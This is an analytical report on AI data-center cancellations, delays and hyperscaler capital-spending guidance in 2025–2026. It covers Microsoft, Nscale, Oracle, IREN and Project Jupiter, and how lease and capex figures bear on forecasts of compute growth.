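Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Pulls Back on Data Centers From Chicago to Jakarta* (2025) reported in April that Microsoft had recently halted talks or delayed work on sites in Indonesia, the UK, Australia, Illinois, North Dakota and Wisconsin. The following week, Microsoft confirmed that it was "slowing or pausing" some construction, including a $1 billion project at three sites in Licking County, Ohio (Fortune, 2025).

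The Ohio news was easier to interpret than a channel check. Microsoft owned the land and announced the decision itself, so there was no risk that an analyst had misheard or counted a deal twice. But Microsoft had announced the project only the previous October, and work was due to start in July 2025 at the earliest. It kept all three sites and set two aside for farming.

In Wisconsin, Microsoft paused later phases of its Mount Pleasant campus in January while work on the first phase continued. It still expected to spend $3.3 billion there by the end of 2026, according to WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on portions of Mount Pleasant project*. TD Cowen's sources said the paused part was for OpenAI, which fits the firm's explanation of the wider retreat.

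Later in April, Wells Fargo analysts reported that Amazon had paused some lease talks, mostly outside the United States. According to Bisnow's *Amazon The Latest Tech Giant To Pause Data Center Leasing*, Amazon had stopped work on some letters of intent and SOQs but had not cancelled any signed leases. Kevin Miller, the vice president in charge of Amazon's data centers, replied that the company routinely considers several sites for the same need and drops the ones it doesn't choose. The analysts had also written that the pause might be normal. Oracle, Meta and Google were still leasing, according to a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail (2025).

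The Wells Fargo analysts also wrote that hyperscalers lease in bursts and then pause to "digest" what they have signed, usually for six to twelve months or less. Google, for example, slowed its leasing in 2024 and walked away from almost 2 gigawatts, then returned in 2025 and leased much faster. If Microsoft was only pausing in this way, it should have resumed leasing by the end of 2025 at the latest.

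### What happened next

Microsoft's financial statements provide a check that doesn't depend on what landlords report. They include the value of leases the company has signed that have not yet begun, mostly for data centers. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) lists a total of $117.0 billion for June 2024. Microsoft reported $105.4 billion for December, so the decline had begun before TD Cowen's February note. By June 2025 the total had fallen to $92.7 billion, according to the notes to Microsoft's financial statements.

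A lease leaves this total when it starts or when the tenant cancels it. Microsoft recorded about $28 billion of newly started leases in the year to June 2025, more than the whole $24 billion decline. The decline therefore looks more like the result of Microsoft taking delivery of buildings it had already leased while signing few new leases than of mass cancellations. SemiAnalysis had described the same pattern.

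By November 2025 Microsoft was looking for capacity wherever it could find it, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. They had found that its leasing stopped after the second quarter of 2024, so the pause lasted somewhat over a year, a little longer than Wells Fargo's range. They estimated that Microsoft had paused more than 3.5 gigawatts it would otherwise have built by 2028. Microsoft had badly underestimated how much other companies, such as Meta, would pay to rent AI chips. It couldn't build data centers quickly enough, so it rented chips from neoclouds and resold the computing, at a lower profit than it would have made from its own.

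OpenAI, meanwhile, had signed contracts worth more than $420 billion with Oracle, and other large contracts with CoreWeave, Nscale, Amazon and Google. In October 2025 it also agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which SemiAnalysis estimates at around 7 gigawatts. That deal made the shortage worse. Microsoft had the right to sell OpenAI's models through its own services but lacked the chips to use that right fully (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026, *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*).

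Microsoft returned to leasing on a much larger scale. By June 2026, its leases that had not yet started totaled $329.1 billion, about three and a half times the figure a year earlier, although some still depended on conditions in the contracts. SemiAnalysis counted more than 10 gigawatts of binding commitments by Microsoft in the first seven months of 2026, including leases, neocloud contracts, power purchases and its own building projects. Microsoft also left some rental deals in 2026, but its total commitments still grew.

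Microsoft's capital spending also rose, to $41 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly half of what it spent in the entire year to June 2025. On the July 2026 earnings call, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had added 88 data centers over the past year in response to "accelerating demand". Even so, management told investors that customers wanted more than its cloud business could supply. SemiAnalysis estimates that most of the capacity Microsoft contracted in 2026 will arrive only in late 2027 and 2028, so the company can't quickly make up for the pause.

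### What the analysts got right

TD Cowen was right that Microsoft was retreating, and if anything, its numbers were too low. Microsoft's April announcements, its accounts and SemiAnalysis' separate research all support this. TD Cowen was also largely right to link the retreat to OpenAI, though Microsoft had more than one reason for giving up the work. If it had taken all of OpenAI's contracts, OpenAI would have supplied close to half the revenue of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, within a few years, at lower returns than Azure usually earns. Microsoft was also slow to build. Oracle's site in Abilene went from groundbreaking to operation in about sixteen months, while the first phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site was still not running after more than two years.

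The oversupply claim is harder to judge. TD Cowen compared Microsoft's capacity with Microsoft's own demand forecast, and Microsoft probably did have more capacity than that forecast required. Microsoft pulled back because of the forecast, which turned out to be far too low.

It was wrong to infer from the cancellations that AI companies in general would need less computing than they had planned. One buyer's forecast is weak evidence for that, particularly when its largest customer has just gained the right to buy computing elsewhere. The problem was visible before Microsoft changed course. By the end of March 2025, TD Cowen had reported that OpenAI's work was moving to Oracle and that Google and Meta were taking over the abandoned sites. If demand had been falling across the industry, landlords would have struggled to find new tenants.

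The news was also less useful to forecasters because it came late. Microsoft had stopped signing leases in mid-2024, about eight months before the February note, and was buying again by autumn 2025. Anyone who treated the note as the start of a slowdown was reacting to a pause that was already more than half over.

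## Cancellations and delays in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 Microsoft was again in the news for giving up AI capacity, after it withdrew from a planned data center in England and let a rental from Oracle lapse. IREN, a neocloud building for Microsoft in Texas, postponed a delivery. Oracle sent its landlord in New Mexico a type of legal notice that companies often use to get out of contracts. Firms that track data-center projects also published large totals of cancellations. There is no good evidence in any of the four company cases that the buyer wanted less computing, although the evidence is better for some cases than for others.

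### Microsoft and Nscale's Loughton site

In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to rent computing from Nscale at a data center that Nscale planned to build in Loughton, northeast of London. Microsoft was to be the anchor tenant, the main customer whose contract justifies construction (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*). Nscale planned to install 23,040 Nvidia chips by early 2027, enough to fill 320 standard racks. They would have used 50 megawatts, with room to expand to 90. The site was one of four in a contract reportedly worth $24 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*).

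*Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the site was due to get electricity by the end of 2026, but Nscale has since learned that the grid connection won't come until the 2030s. Chips bought for 2027 would have sat unused for years and been outdated by the time they had power.

Electricity delays are a sufficient reason to leave the project, but Microsoft didn't publicly give that reason. It told Network World only that the decision "relates to a single site" (Patrizio, 2026, *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*). Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and said its other contracts were unaffected. Nscale had a strong incentive to present the problem as local because it was about to sell shares to the public, and Microsoft and Anthropic accounted for about 85% of its contracts.

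Nscale was also having trouble in Norway. Its flagship site there was six months behind schedule, with 6.4 of a planned 30 megawatts running, according to *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO* (Dina, 2026). Wheatley mentions cooling leaks and a fire at a Norwegian site. Microsoft may therefore have been losing patience with Nscale as well as with the British grid.

Microsoft is still working with Nscale in Norway, Portugal and the United States, and Nscale's share prospectus lists agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion that run until 2033. Microsoft has also signed a letter of intent for a campus in West Virginia, though such letters are rarely binding. A person familiar with the matter described Loughton as a small part of the companies' agreements, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Loughton's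 50 megawatts equal about 0.5% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis counted in Microsoft's new commitments for the first seven months of 2026.

OpenAI had already withdrawn from a British version of Stargate earlier in the year, blaming high energy costs. Both withdrawals are better evidence of conditions in Britain than of an AI slowdown. Ingham cites figures from the energy regulator Ofgem showing that the electricity demand covered by British grid-connection offers rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, with data centers accounting for at least 80 of those.

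Ofgem thinks speculative projects are holding places in this queue. It has proposed that large data centers pay £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer, and lose the money if they leave early. For a 50-megawatt site, that would be roughly £12–36 million. If the fee works, many developers will drop projects they were unlikely to build. The press would report a wave of cancellations, even though projects with real customers would get power sooner.

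### The Oracle rental that Microsoft let lapse

In 2023 Microsoft agreed to rent AI computing from Oracle for several years to support conversational search in Bing. Oracle disclosed neither the price nor the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports Microsoft Is Winding Down Oracle AI Cloud Use* (2026). Microsoft declined to renew the contract and spent some months in 2026 switching off the rented machines. People familiar with the matter said the hardware used older Nvidia chips and no longer met Microsoft's specifications, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026).

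Microsoft let its contract with Oracle expire rather than cancelling it. Microsoft used the capacity for the agreed term, and Oracle still has the chips, so the world's supply of computing falls only if Oracle can't find another customer or retires the machines.

More worryingly, the end of Microsoft's server rental from Oracle could mean that the computing shortage is easing. When Microsoft first rented servers from Oracle, a major rival, observers took it as an early sign of a severe shortage, according to *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *微软据报逐步终止甲骨文算力租约* (凤凰网, 2026) cites a narrower interpretation, that Microsoft, the world's largest renter of computing, no longer wants to pay for old chips.

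Rental prices for old chips are a useful check on both. In a glut, customers would give up the oldest and least efficient chips first, and owners would have to cut prices to keep them rented. Oracle said in September that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at 20% above the original price, which suggests other customers were still short of computing. But Oracle is a seller, and its statement leaves out contracts that customers didn't renew, like Microsoft's. The renewals are therefore evidence against a general glut, but fairly weak evidence about the machines Microsoft gave up.

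### IREN's late delivery

IREN has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to rent servers to Microsoft at a data center in Childress, Texas. On November 5, 2026, IREN postponed its target for having contracts worth more than $4 billion in annual revenue in operation, from the end of 2026 to January 2027, or the end of February at the latest. Microsoft's contract averages about $1.9 billion a year, so the target must include other customers.

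IREN said the delay occurred because Microsoft had asked for a different network design. The network lets many chips work together on one model, and changing it can require new equipment and cabling before the customer accepts the system. Co-chief executive Daniel Roberts told analysts that Microsoft wanted the change to serve the newest frontier models. He added that the extra cost was negligible, that IREN would pay no penalty, and that demand had never been stronger, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call.

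A few days earlier, The Information had reported that rising borrowing costs were putting pressure on IREN and that the Childress project was running late, according to a Hong Kong summary, now財經's *AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*. Microsoft had just reported spending about $5 billion less than expected in the July–September quarter because leased capacity wasn't ready. People familiar with the matter named IREN as one of the late suppliers but didn't know how much of the $5 billion it accounted for.

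If they are right, the site was behind schedule before IREN announced the redesign, so the redesign can't fully explain the delay. Both accounts may be partly true, since a customer loses less by asking for changes at a site that is already late. In both accounts, Microsoft was waiting for the capacity and hadn't tried to give it up.

The announced delay is also small. If all of the capacity behind the $4 billion target arrived two months late, IREN would collect about $700 million of revenue later than planned, and Microsoft would go without some chips for those two months.

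On the day it announced the delay, IREN also announced a new five-year contract in which the customer pays 90% of the cost of the chips in advance. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that Microsoft's prepayment was about a third of the chip cost on the same basis. It also points out that Microsoft's terms come from a contract IREN filed with regulators, while the 90% figure comes from a press release. A customer who pays in advance takes on much of the risk that IREN will deliver late. A customer who could easily get chips elsewhere would have little reason to take that risk, so the prepayment is better evidence of demand than executives' statements on earnings calls.

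Microsoft may still become less willing to rent from neoclouds. It has committed more than $80 billion to them, and Bloomberg reported that some senior managers had "buyer's remorse" over high costs and late projects. Microsoft is supervising projects by IREN, Nebius and Nscale more closely and leaving some it considers risky. It is debating whether to sign any new neocloud deals, as EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) also reports.

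These managers are complaining that capacity is expensive and late, not that there is too much of it. But the effect on AI progress depends on whether Microsoft builds more of its own data centers. If it signs fewer rental contracts and builds more, its computing capacity will grow more slowly for a year or two and then catch up. If it signs fewer without building more, that would look much more like the pullback from weak demand that many people thought they saw in 2025.

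### Force majeure at Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico for OpenAI's use, is far larger than the Loughton site (Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Issues Force Majeure Warning*). OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts of capacity in total at the end of 2025. Oracle is the campus's tenant, and the developer belongs to Blue Owl, an investment firm. The site is due to open in 2028.

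In September 2026 Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice that cited possible delays in securing power. A force majeure clause excuses a company from some of its contractual duties while an event outside its control, such as a natural disaster, stops it from performing them. The contract determines which events qualify and what relief the company gets, which may be more time or smaller payments. Some contracts also let either side leave if the problem lasts long enough.

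A source told Reuters that Oracle cannot end the lease under any circumstances and is responsible for the cost of the project's debt, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Blue Owl has about $3 billion of its own money in the project. Lenders who expect rent to repay a loan have an interest in a lease that the tenant can't end.

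The lease sets a lower rent during development and a higher rent for the years after that. Oracle's force majeure notice extends the lower-rent period and delays the higher rent, which still runs for its full planned length. If power came a year late, for example, Oracle would pay the lower rent for an extra year. Without this relief, it might have to pay full rent for a campus it couldn't use.

According to the same source, Blue Owl's annual return on its investment is 9% during development and around 11% after completion. If both rates apply to the full $3 billion, a one-year delay would postpone about $60 million of income for Blue Owl. That is small for a project of this size, but Oracle's shares fell about 4% on the news.

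Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule". It also said the notice was not an exit and the two sides remained aligned, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*. Blue Owl said the notice didn't change the financial commitments to the project. A company may give notice of a delay even when a project is on schedule, because contracts often require notice soon after the company learns of a possible problem, and it can lose its right to relief if it waits.

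According to Reuters' source, the contract made Oracle responsible for securing power. Oracle is therefore asking for relief from the consequences of a failure in its own part of the project, and it presumably has to show that the cause is outside its control.

The notice is good evidence that Oracle considers a power delay possible, but poor evidence about demand, because a tenant would try to save money this way whether or not it still wanted the campus. Oracle's decision to stay is also poor evidence of demand, because it has no right to leave. Whether Oracle and OpenAI look for replacement capacity if the site is late would be better evidence, since a tenant that needed the computing would try to get it elsewhere.

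### What the totals count

None of these four cases is a cancelled data center. Nscale still intends to build at Loughton, Oracle still owns the old chips, IREN expects to deliver within months, and Project Jupiter is officially on time. The best-known totals of cancelled projects mostly count things other than cancellations, and they differ from one another.

The clearest figures come from Relae, which tracks opposition to data centers in the United States. It counted 16 projects that stopped in the third quarter of 2026 because of community opposition, compared with seven a year earlier, and estimated the planned investment in the 16 projects at $64 billion. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), local governments formally rejected seven of the projects and blocked four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The count covers only projects stopped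 by opposition. Some of the five withdrawals may also have had other causes, since a developer without a tenant or a loan has less reason to keep fighting local opposition.

The first-quarter total is about twice as large, but it also includes delayed projects. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reports that local activism "blocked or delayed" $130 billion of US projects in those three months, compared with $156 billion in all of 2025. A project that a hearing delays by six months can count at full value even if it later goes ahead. So the drop from $130 billion to $64 billion doesn't mean that opposition weakened over the summer. The narrower count of stopped projects more than doubled from the year before.

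A third figure covers more causes, including local opposition, high interest rates and weak bond markets. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that 47 large projects had fallen through in 2026 by late October, based on data from RegLayer, a regulatory-intelligence firm. Relae's 16 projects may be among the 47, so adding the two counts could count some projects twice.

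The coverage of the three counts doesn't include the most useful figure for a forecaster, the number of these projects that had both a tenant and a power supply. A project with both would probably have added computing capacity within a few years, while one with neither may have been little more than an option on some land. Developers generally need zoning approval before construction, so the 11 projects that local governments stopped were probably at an early stage.

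Dollar totals are also hard to convert into computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the roughly one-gigawatt Abilene site costs $32 billion, and at that rate $64 billion would pay for about two gigawatts. But a developer who plans to lease out a building may announce only the cost of the building and its power equipment, not the tenant's chips. If the building and power equipment make up a quarter of the full cost, $64 billion could represent about eight gigawatts.

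Many of the projects would probably have failed anyway. Christian also cites analysts at the research firm Bernstein, who think that only about 35% of planned facilities are feasible. If that rate applied to Relae's projects, only about $22 billion of the $64 billion would otherwise have been built. This adjustment is crude, because the projects that provoke opposition may be more serious than average, and Bernstein may already have allowed for opposition in its estimate. Still, forecasters who already expected some announced data centers never to open should subtract only part of the canceled capacity from their forecasts.

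### Local opposition and proposed moratoriums

Opponents of data centers object to the strain on power grids and water systems and to noise and air pollution, and they doubt that the economic benefits will appear. TechRadar reports that 59% of Americans oppose an AI data center in their own community. Developers have begun to sue over rejected projects and have won some early victories, so not every rejection will stand.

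When one county refuses a data center, the developer usually moves the project rather than cancelling it. The developer loses the money it spent on the site and perhaps a year or more, then tries again where officials are friendlier. The tenant can also go to a rival developer whose site is further along. Finding another site gets harder as more counties refuse, particularly if the remaining ones have little spare power.

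A statewide pause would be more serious because it would rule out every county at once. In October 2026 a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium on data centers in Virginia, DCD reported. Northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and companies value sites there partly because so many other data centers are nearby. A pause would send new projects to other states, where developers might have to wait for power lines and substations that Virginia already has.

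The November midterm elections, which McLaren describes as "ruled by data center ballot measures", drew more national attention to the issue. Voters' reactions were less uniform than that description suggests. Planetizen, which published McLaren's article, also summarized a Daily Yonder report that found mixed effects in rural counties with data centers. On November 23, Planetizen carried an Alabama Reflector story about leading House Democrats who want a national moratorium on new data centers. One of them, Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, wants the current approach to change immediately.

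Companies could avoid a single state's moratorium by building in another state, but a national one would leave them to build abroad or do without new data centers. A national moratorium would also be harder to pass, because it would need the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature.

A ban on new data-center projects would take time to affect AI. Very large data centers take two to three years to build, so if a ban took effect in early 2027 and spared projects already under construction, it would first block those due to open in 2029 or 2030. It would block smaller ones due to open from 2028. Forecasts for 2027 would hardly change, but forecasts for the end of the decade might change a good deal if several large states acted together.

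This kind of restriction also differs from the deliberate restraint some AI companies have discussed. Most local opponents want to protect their electricity bills, water and surroundings. They would slow AI only as a side effect, and would have no reason to object if the same chips went to another state.

### How blocked supply slows the growth of compute

A shortage of power or permits doesn't imply that customers want less AI. If anything, a long queue for the grid suggests that many developers expect to find tenants, although Ofgem's concerns about speculation make this weak evidence too. The Loughton exit therefore isn't a sign that AI products are disappointing. Blocked supply still matters to forecasters, because chips without power can't be used for training.

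The effect of blocked supply depends on whether it causes a steady delay or limits growth. Suppose the industry plans to double its computing capacity every nine months, but a tenth of the new capacity always arrives a year late. Total capacity would then stay about 6% below plan. The industry would reach each level of capacity about three and a half weeks late, but capacity would still double every nine months. Even if half of all new capacity were a year late, the industry would reach each level a little under five months late.

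The outcome is worse if the obstacle limits how much capacity the industry can add each year. If grid connections, turbines and permits allowed only a fixed number of new gigawatts annually, capacity would grow by a smaller percentage each year. Companies could partly compensate by installing chips that do more calculations per watt, but power would no longer allow the exponential growth that many forecasts assume. Under Whitfill's model, this kind of slowdown delays AI by more and more over time.

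The 2026 cases look more like steady delays. IREN expects to be a month or two late, and Microsoft has other sites that can replace Loughton's 50 megawatts many times over. Project Jupiter could matter more because it is so large and OpenAI would find it hard to replace quickly, but it isn't late yet. Of these signs, the growing number of local refusals is the most likely to end up limiting construction, since each refusal leaves fewer places to build. That would happen only if refusals spread faster than developers can find new sites. The published totals can't show whether this is happening because they don't separate projects that have tenants and power from the rest.

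## How to read capital-spending guidance

Unlike the totals of cancelled projects, capital-spending guidance comes from the companies that use the data centers, and anyone can compare it with their reported spending a few months later. But the four big hyperscalers calculate capital spending differently from one another, and a company can lower its guidance without planning to buy fewer chips. In July 2026, Microsoft cut its forecast by $15 billion by changing how long it assumes its buildings will last.

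### What the figure includes

Cash capex is the money a company pays for property and equipment during a period. Amazon's guidance is for cash capex. Microsoft's also includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. Any other lease is an operating lease, and its rent is a running cost that is not counted in capex.

Meta also counts finance leases in its capex, but it adds only the principal it repays, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Microsoft adds the full value of a finance lease in the quarter when the lease begins. If each company signed a $3 billion, 15-year finance lease, Microsoft would add $3 billion to a single quarter's capex, while Meta would add an average of $200 million a year.

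A company can have two correct capital-spending figures for the same quarter. Microsoft reported capex of $45.2 billion for July–September 2026, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, but paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The cash and leases don't add up exactly to the total because Microsoft doesn't pay for all equipment in the quarter it arrives.

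The July change affected which leases count as finance leases. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's remaining life is a finance lease, and companies commonly take "most" to mean at least 75%. Microsoft used to assume that a data center lasts 15 years, so a 15-year lease on a new one covered its whole life. It now assumes 25 years, so the same lease covers 60% of the data center's life and will usually be an operating lease, which stays out of capex. Microsoft told investors that its investment plans for 2026 were otherwise unchanged, but its capex forecast fell from $190 billion to $175 billion.

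*Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), a Reuters story in The Star, attributed the lower forecast to the accounting change. *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, instead reported that Microsoft had chosen to cut its forecast for fiscal 2027, easing fears of reckless AI spending. Microsoft hadn't cut its plans, and the forecast was for calendar 2026, whereas its fiscal 2027 runs from July 2026 to June 2027. When spending grows this fast, confusing fiscal and calendar years can create a large error. Microsoft's capex was about $145 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, and it expects about $170 billion for the calendar year.

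Capex also leaves out much of the computing that hyperscalers rent. Alphabet's managers said in July that they would use outside capacity, such as SpaceX's, to serve large customers until their own was ready, according to a summary of the earnings call in StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Capacity bought as a service is an operating expense. But if the contract counts as a finance lease, the capacity enters capex on delivery, so a neocloud that delivers late can lower Microsoft's capex.

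Capital-spending guidance can also leave out spending on jointly owned sites. Meta owns 20% of data-center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, according to Fitzgerald. Its partners supply the other 80%, about $33 billion, and Meta will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald isn't sure whether even Meta's own share will appear in its capital spending.

Some capex has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the rest goes to warehouses and delivery. Cloud companies also buy ordinary processors and storage, although AI agents increasingly use those too.

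Money spent on servers adds computing capacity much sooner than money spent on buildings. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which it expects to last seven to 40 years.

Microsoft's total capex is misleading because the share spent on processors and other short-lived equipment has risen so much. In July–September 2025 that share was about half, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later it was about three quarters. Total capex grew by 30% over that year, but spending on short-lived equipment roughly doubled, from about $17 billion to about $34 billion, partly because memory and storage prices rose.

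### Guidance and spending since early 2025

The table compares the companies' forecasts with what they spent, in billions of dollars. The 2025 forecasts are from the companies' earnings calls. Most of the 2026 figures are from Fitzgerald, who compiles them from such calls. Microsoft's own statements confirm its 2026 figures.

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2025, early 2025 | about 100 | about 75 | 60–65 | over 80 (year to June 2025) |
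| Forecast for 2025, October 2025 | about 125 | 91–93 | 70–72 | none for the calendar year |
| Spent in 2025 | about 130 | about 91 | about 72 | about 118 |
| Forecast for 2026, early 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 115–135 | none for the calendar year |
| Forecast for 2026, July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 130–145 | 175 (190 in April) |
| Forecast for 2026, October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 |
| Spent, January–September 2026 | about 179 | 132 | 86 | 118 |
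| Spent, July–September 2026 | 78.7 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 45.2 |

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent more in 2025 than they forecast at the start of the year. The overshoot was about 30% at Amazon, about 20% at Alphabet, and about 15% at Meta, measured from the middle of its first range. Microsoft also overshot, spending $34.9 billion in July–September 2025 after predicting $30 billion. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, explained, "We know we're behind. We do need to spend."

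The pattern continued into 2026. Alphabet raised its range twice, first to $180–190 billion and then, in July, to $195–205 billion, according to FN2's *Earnings Intelligence*. Given this record, investors should expect a company to raise its guidance during the year. Unchanged guidance is therefore a slightly weak sign, and a company that spends less than it forecast deserves a closer look. Microsoft, for example, forecast more than $50 billion for July–September 2026 and spent less than it had forecast.

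Amazon hasn't announced a spending cut and expects to spend more in 2027, although its row appears to show a sharp drop in the fourth quarter. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon had spent about $179 billion by the end of September. To finish the year at its guidance of $220 billion, it would have to spend only about $41 billion in the fourth quarter, barely half of what it spent in the third. The apparent drop is partly because the guidance is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's spending figures include finance leases. Amazon may also exceed its guidance again.

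### The October 2026 reduction

In July the four companies' forecasts for 2026 added up to $720–745 billion. By the end of October the total was $720–740 billion, because Microsoft had cut its single figure by $5 billion and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The midpoint fell about 0.3%, from $732.5 billion to $730 billion.

In the same announcements, the companies reported spending more than $210 billion in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the second quarter. Headlines could accurately have reported either falling guidance or record spending.

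Hood attributed Microsoft's reduction to late deliveries from outside suppliers, such as those at neocloud sites in Texas and elsewhere. Some of this capacity will now arrive in the first half of 2027. Companies count finance leases as capex when the leases begin, so a delivery that slips from December to January lowers one year's total and raises the next.

The timing of leases can distort growth rates. Suppose Microsoft had planned to spend $175 billion in 2026 and $230 billion in 2027, an increase of 31%. If $5 billion of leased chips arrive in January 2027 instead of December 2026, the totals become $170 billion and $235 billion, and the increase becomes 38%. Spending then looks weaker in 2026 and growth looks faster in 2027, although the only change is that some chips arrived a month late.

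Microsoft might blame its suppliers whatever the real cause, so its sales are better evidence than its explanation. It had forecast growth of about 45% for Azure, its cloud business, and reported 48% despite the missing capacity. It forecast 49–50% for the next quarter. When engineers found ways to get more out of existing chips, Microsoft gave the extra capacity to customers building AI applications, and revenue from them rose. If Microsoft had cut its spending because customers were losing interest, Azure's growth should have slowed, or at least Microsoft should have had trouble selling the extra capacity.

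### What companies have already agreed to buy

The October guidance covers only the last months of 2026, and a company can change it on the next earnings call without breaking a contract. Purchase commitments and signed leases that have not yet started run for years and can be expensive to leave, so they are better evidence of what a company expects to need in 2028 or 2029.

Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations total more than five times its expected 2026 capex. They extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

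Only part of that money will become capex. The agreements include energy, which is a running cost, and inventory, including equipment for the AI chip systems that Alphabet sells to other companies. Those systems add to the world's computing capacity but not to Alphabet's capex. According to StatementDog's summary, Alphabet expects only a small part of the revenue from these sales in 2026 and much more in 2027. The commitments that become capex will appear in future guidance, so adding the two figures would count some spending twice.

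Microsoft's lease commitments have twice been a better guide to its plans than its capital-spending guidance. During its 2025 pullback, the company met its spending forecast while its total of leases not yet begun shrank. In July 2026, its capital-spending forecast fell by $15 billion, although that lease total had more than tripled in a year.

Lease totals are a rough guide. Jonathan Neilson, who runs investor relations at Microsoft, told Reuters that the timing of lease signings "can be lumpy". One very large lease signed in early July instead of late June could make a quarter look weak. Microsoft's leases also start at any time between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033, so the total alone doesn't show when the buildings will be ready.

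Companies can also get out of some purchase commitments, much as they can with leases, or ask for later delivery. Alphabet's total doesn't show how much it could cancel or delay, or what that would cost.

How easily a company can get out of a commitment depends on the market. While chips and powered buildings are scarce, a supplier can release a customer and quickly find another. In a slump, the case that worries forecasters most, the supplier can't find a replacement and has strong reason to enforce the contract. If demand for AI collapsed, some of the capacity already under contract would probably arrive anyway, and compute would keep growing for a while after companies stopped signing new deals.

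In July an analyst asked Hood how Microsoft would protect itself if the industry had overbuilt. Hood answered that processors were the largest part of its spending and had fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow those purchases if demand changed. It could also reschedule much of its construction or stagger the installation of chips in its buildings. By this account, Microsoft could keep nearly all of its leases and still add much less computing capacity than planned. A fall in the share of capex going to short-lived equipment would be an earlier sign of such a cutback than lease totals.

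### From dollars to computing power

The amount of computing a company adds depends on how much it spends on chips and related equipment, and on how much performance each dollar buys, which can change quickly with prices. In April, Microsoft (2026) forecast about $190 billion of capital spending for the calendar year and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices.

According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the forecast was 61% above Microsoft's 2025 spending, and analysts had expected $154.6 billion. Without the price increases, Microsoft would have forecast about $165 billion, 40% more than in 2025. If the analysts hadn't allowed for higher component prices, those prices explain about 70% of the gap between the forecast and the analysts' estimate. A forecaster who read the new figure as a sign of faster AI progress would have overreacted.

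Better chips, by contrast, let each dollar of spending buy more computing power. Microsoft says its Maia 200 chip delivers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest other hardware it runs. This is Microsoft's figure for its own product, and the company still buys many chips from Nvidia and AMD, so the average gain across its purchases may be quite different.

Power capacity offers a partial check on spending figures. Microsoft said it had added about a gigawatt in each of the first two quarters of 2026, while its capex rose 29%, from $31.9 billion to $41 billion. This shows how loosely quarterly spending and new capacity are connected. Microsoft may not have got less computing for its money, because newer chips do more work per watt and companies pay for some equipment before switching it on. It expects its total capacity to roughly double in two years, which is about 41% a year and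 well below the recent growth of its capex. Its AI capacity has probably grown faster than the total, since it planned an 80% increase for fiscal 2026 alone.

A high growth rate also gets harder to sustain as spending gets larger. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and will spend about $730 billion in 2026 if they meet their guidance. Spending therefore grew about 64% in 2025 and would grow 78% in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027, which would be another record, but growth would fall to 37%.

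An example shows how such a path could affect compute. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of computing, and one unit costs $1 billion in the first year. In the second year a dollar buys 30% more performance, but in the third year expensive memory limits the gain to 10%. The company doesn't retire any chips.

| Year | Spending | Computing per $1 billion | Units bought | Total at year's end | Growth in total |
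|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | 1.00 | 100 | 200 | 100% |
| 2 | $180 billion | 1.30 | 234 | 434 | 117% |
| 3 | $250 billion | 1.43 | 358 | 792 | 82% |

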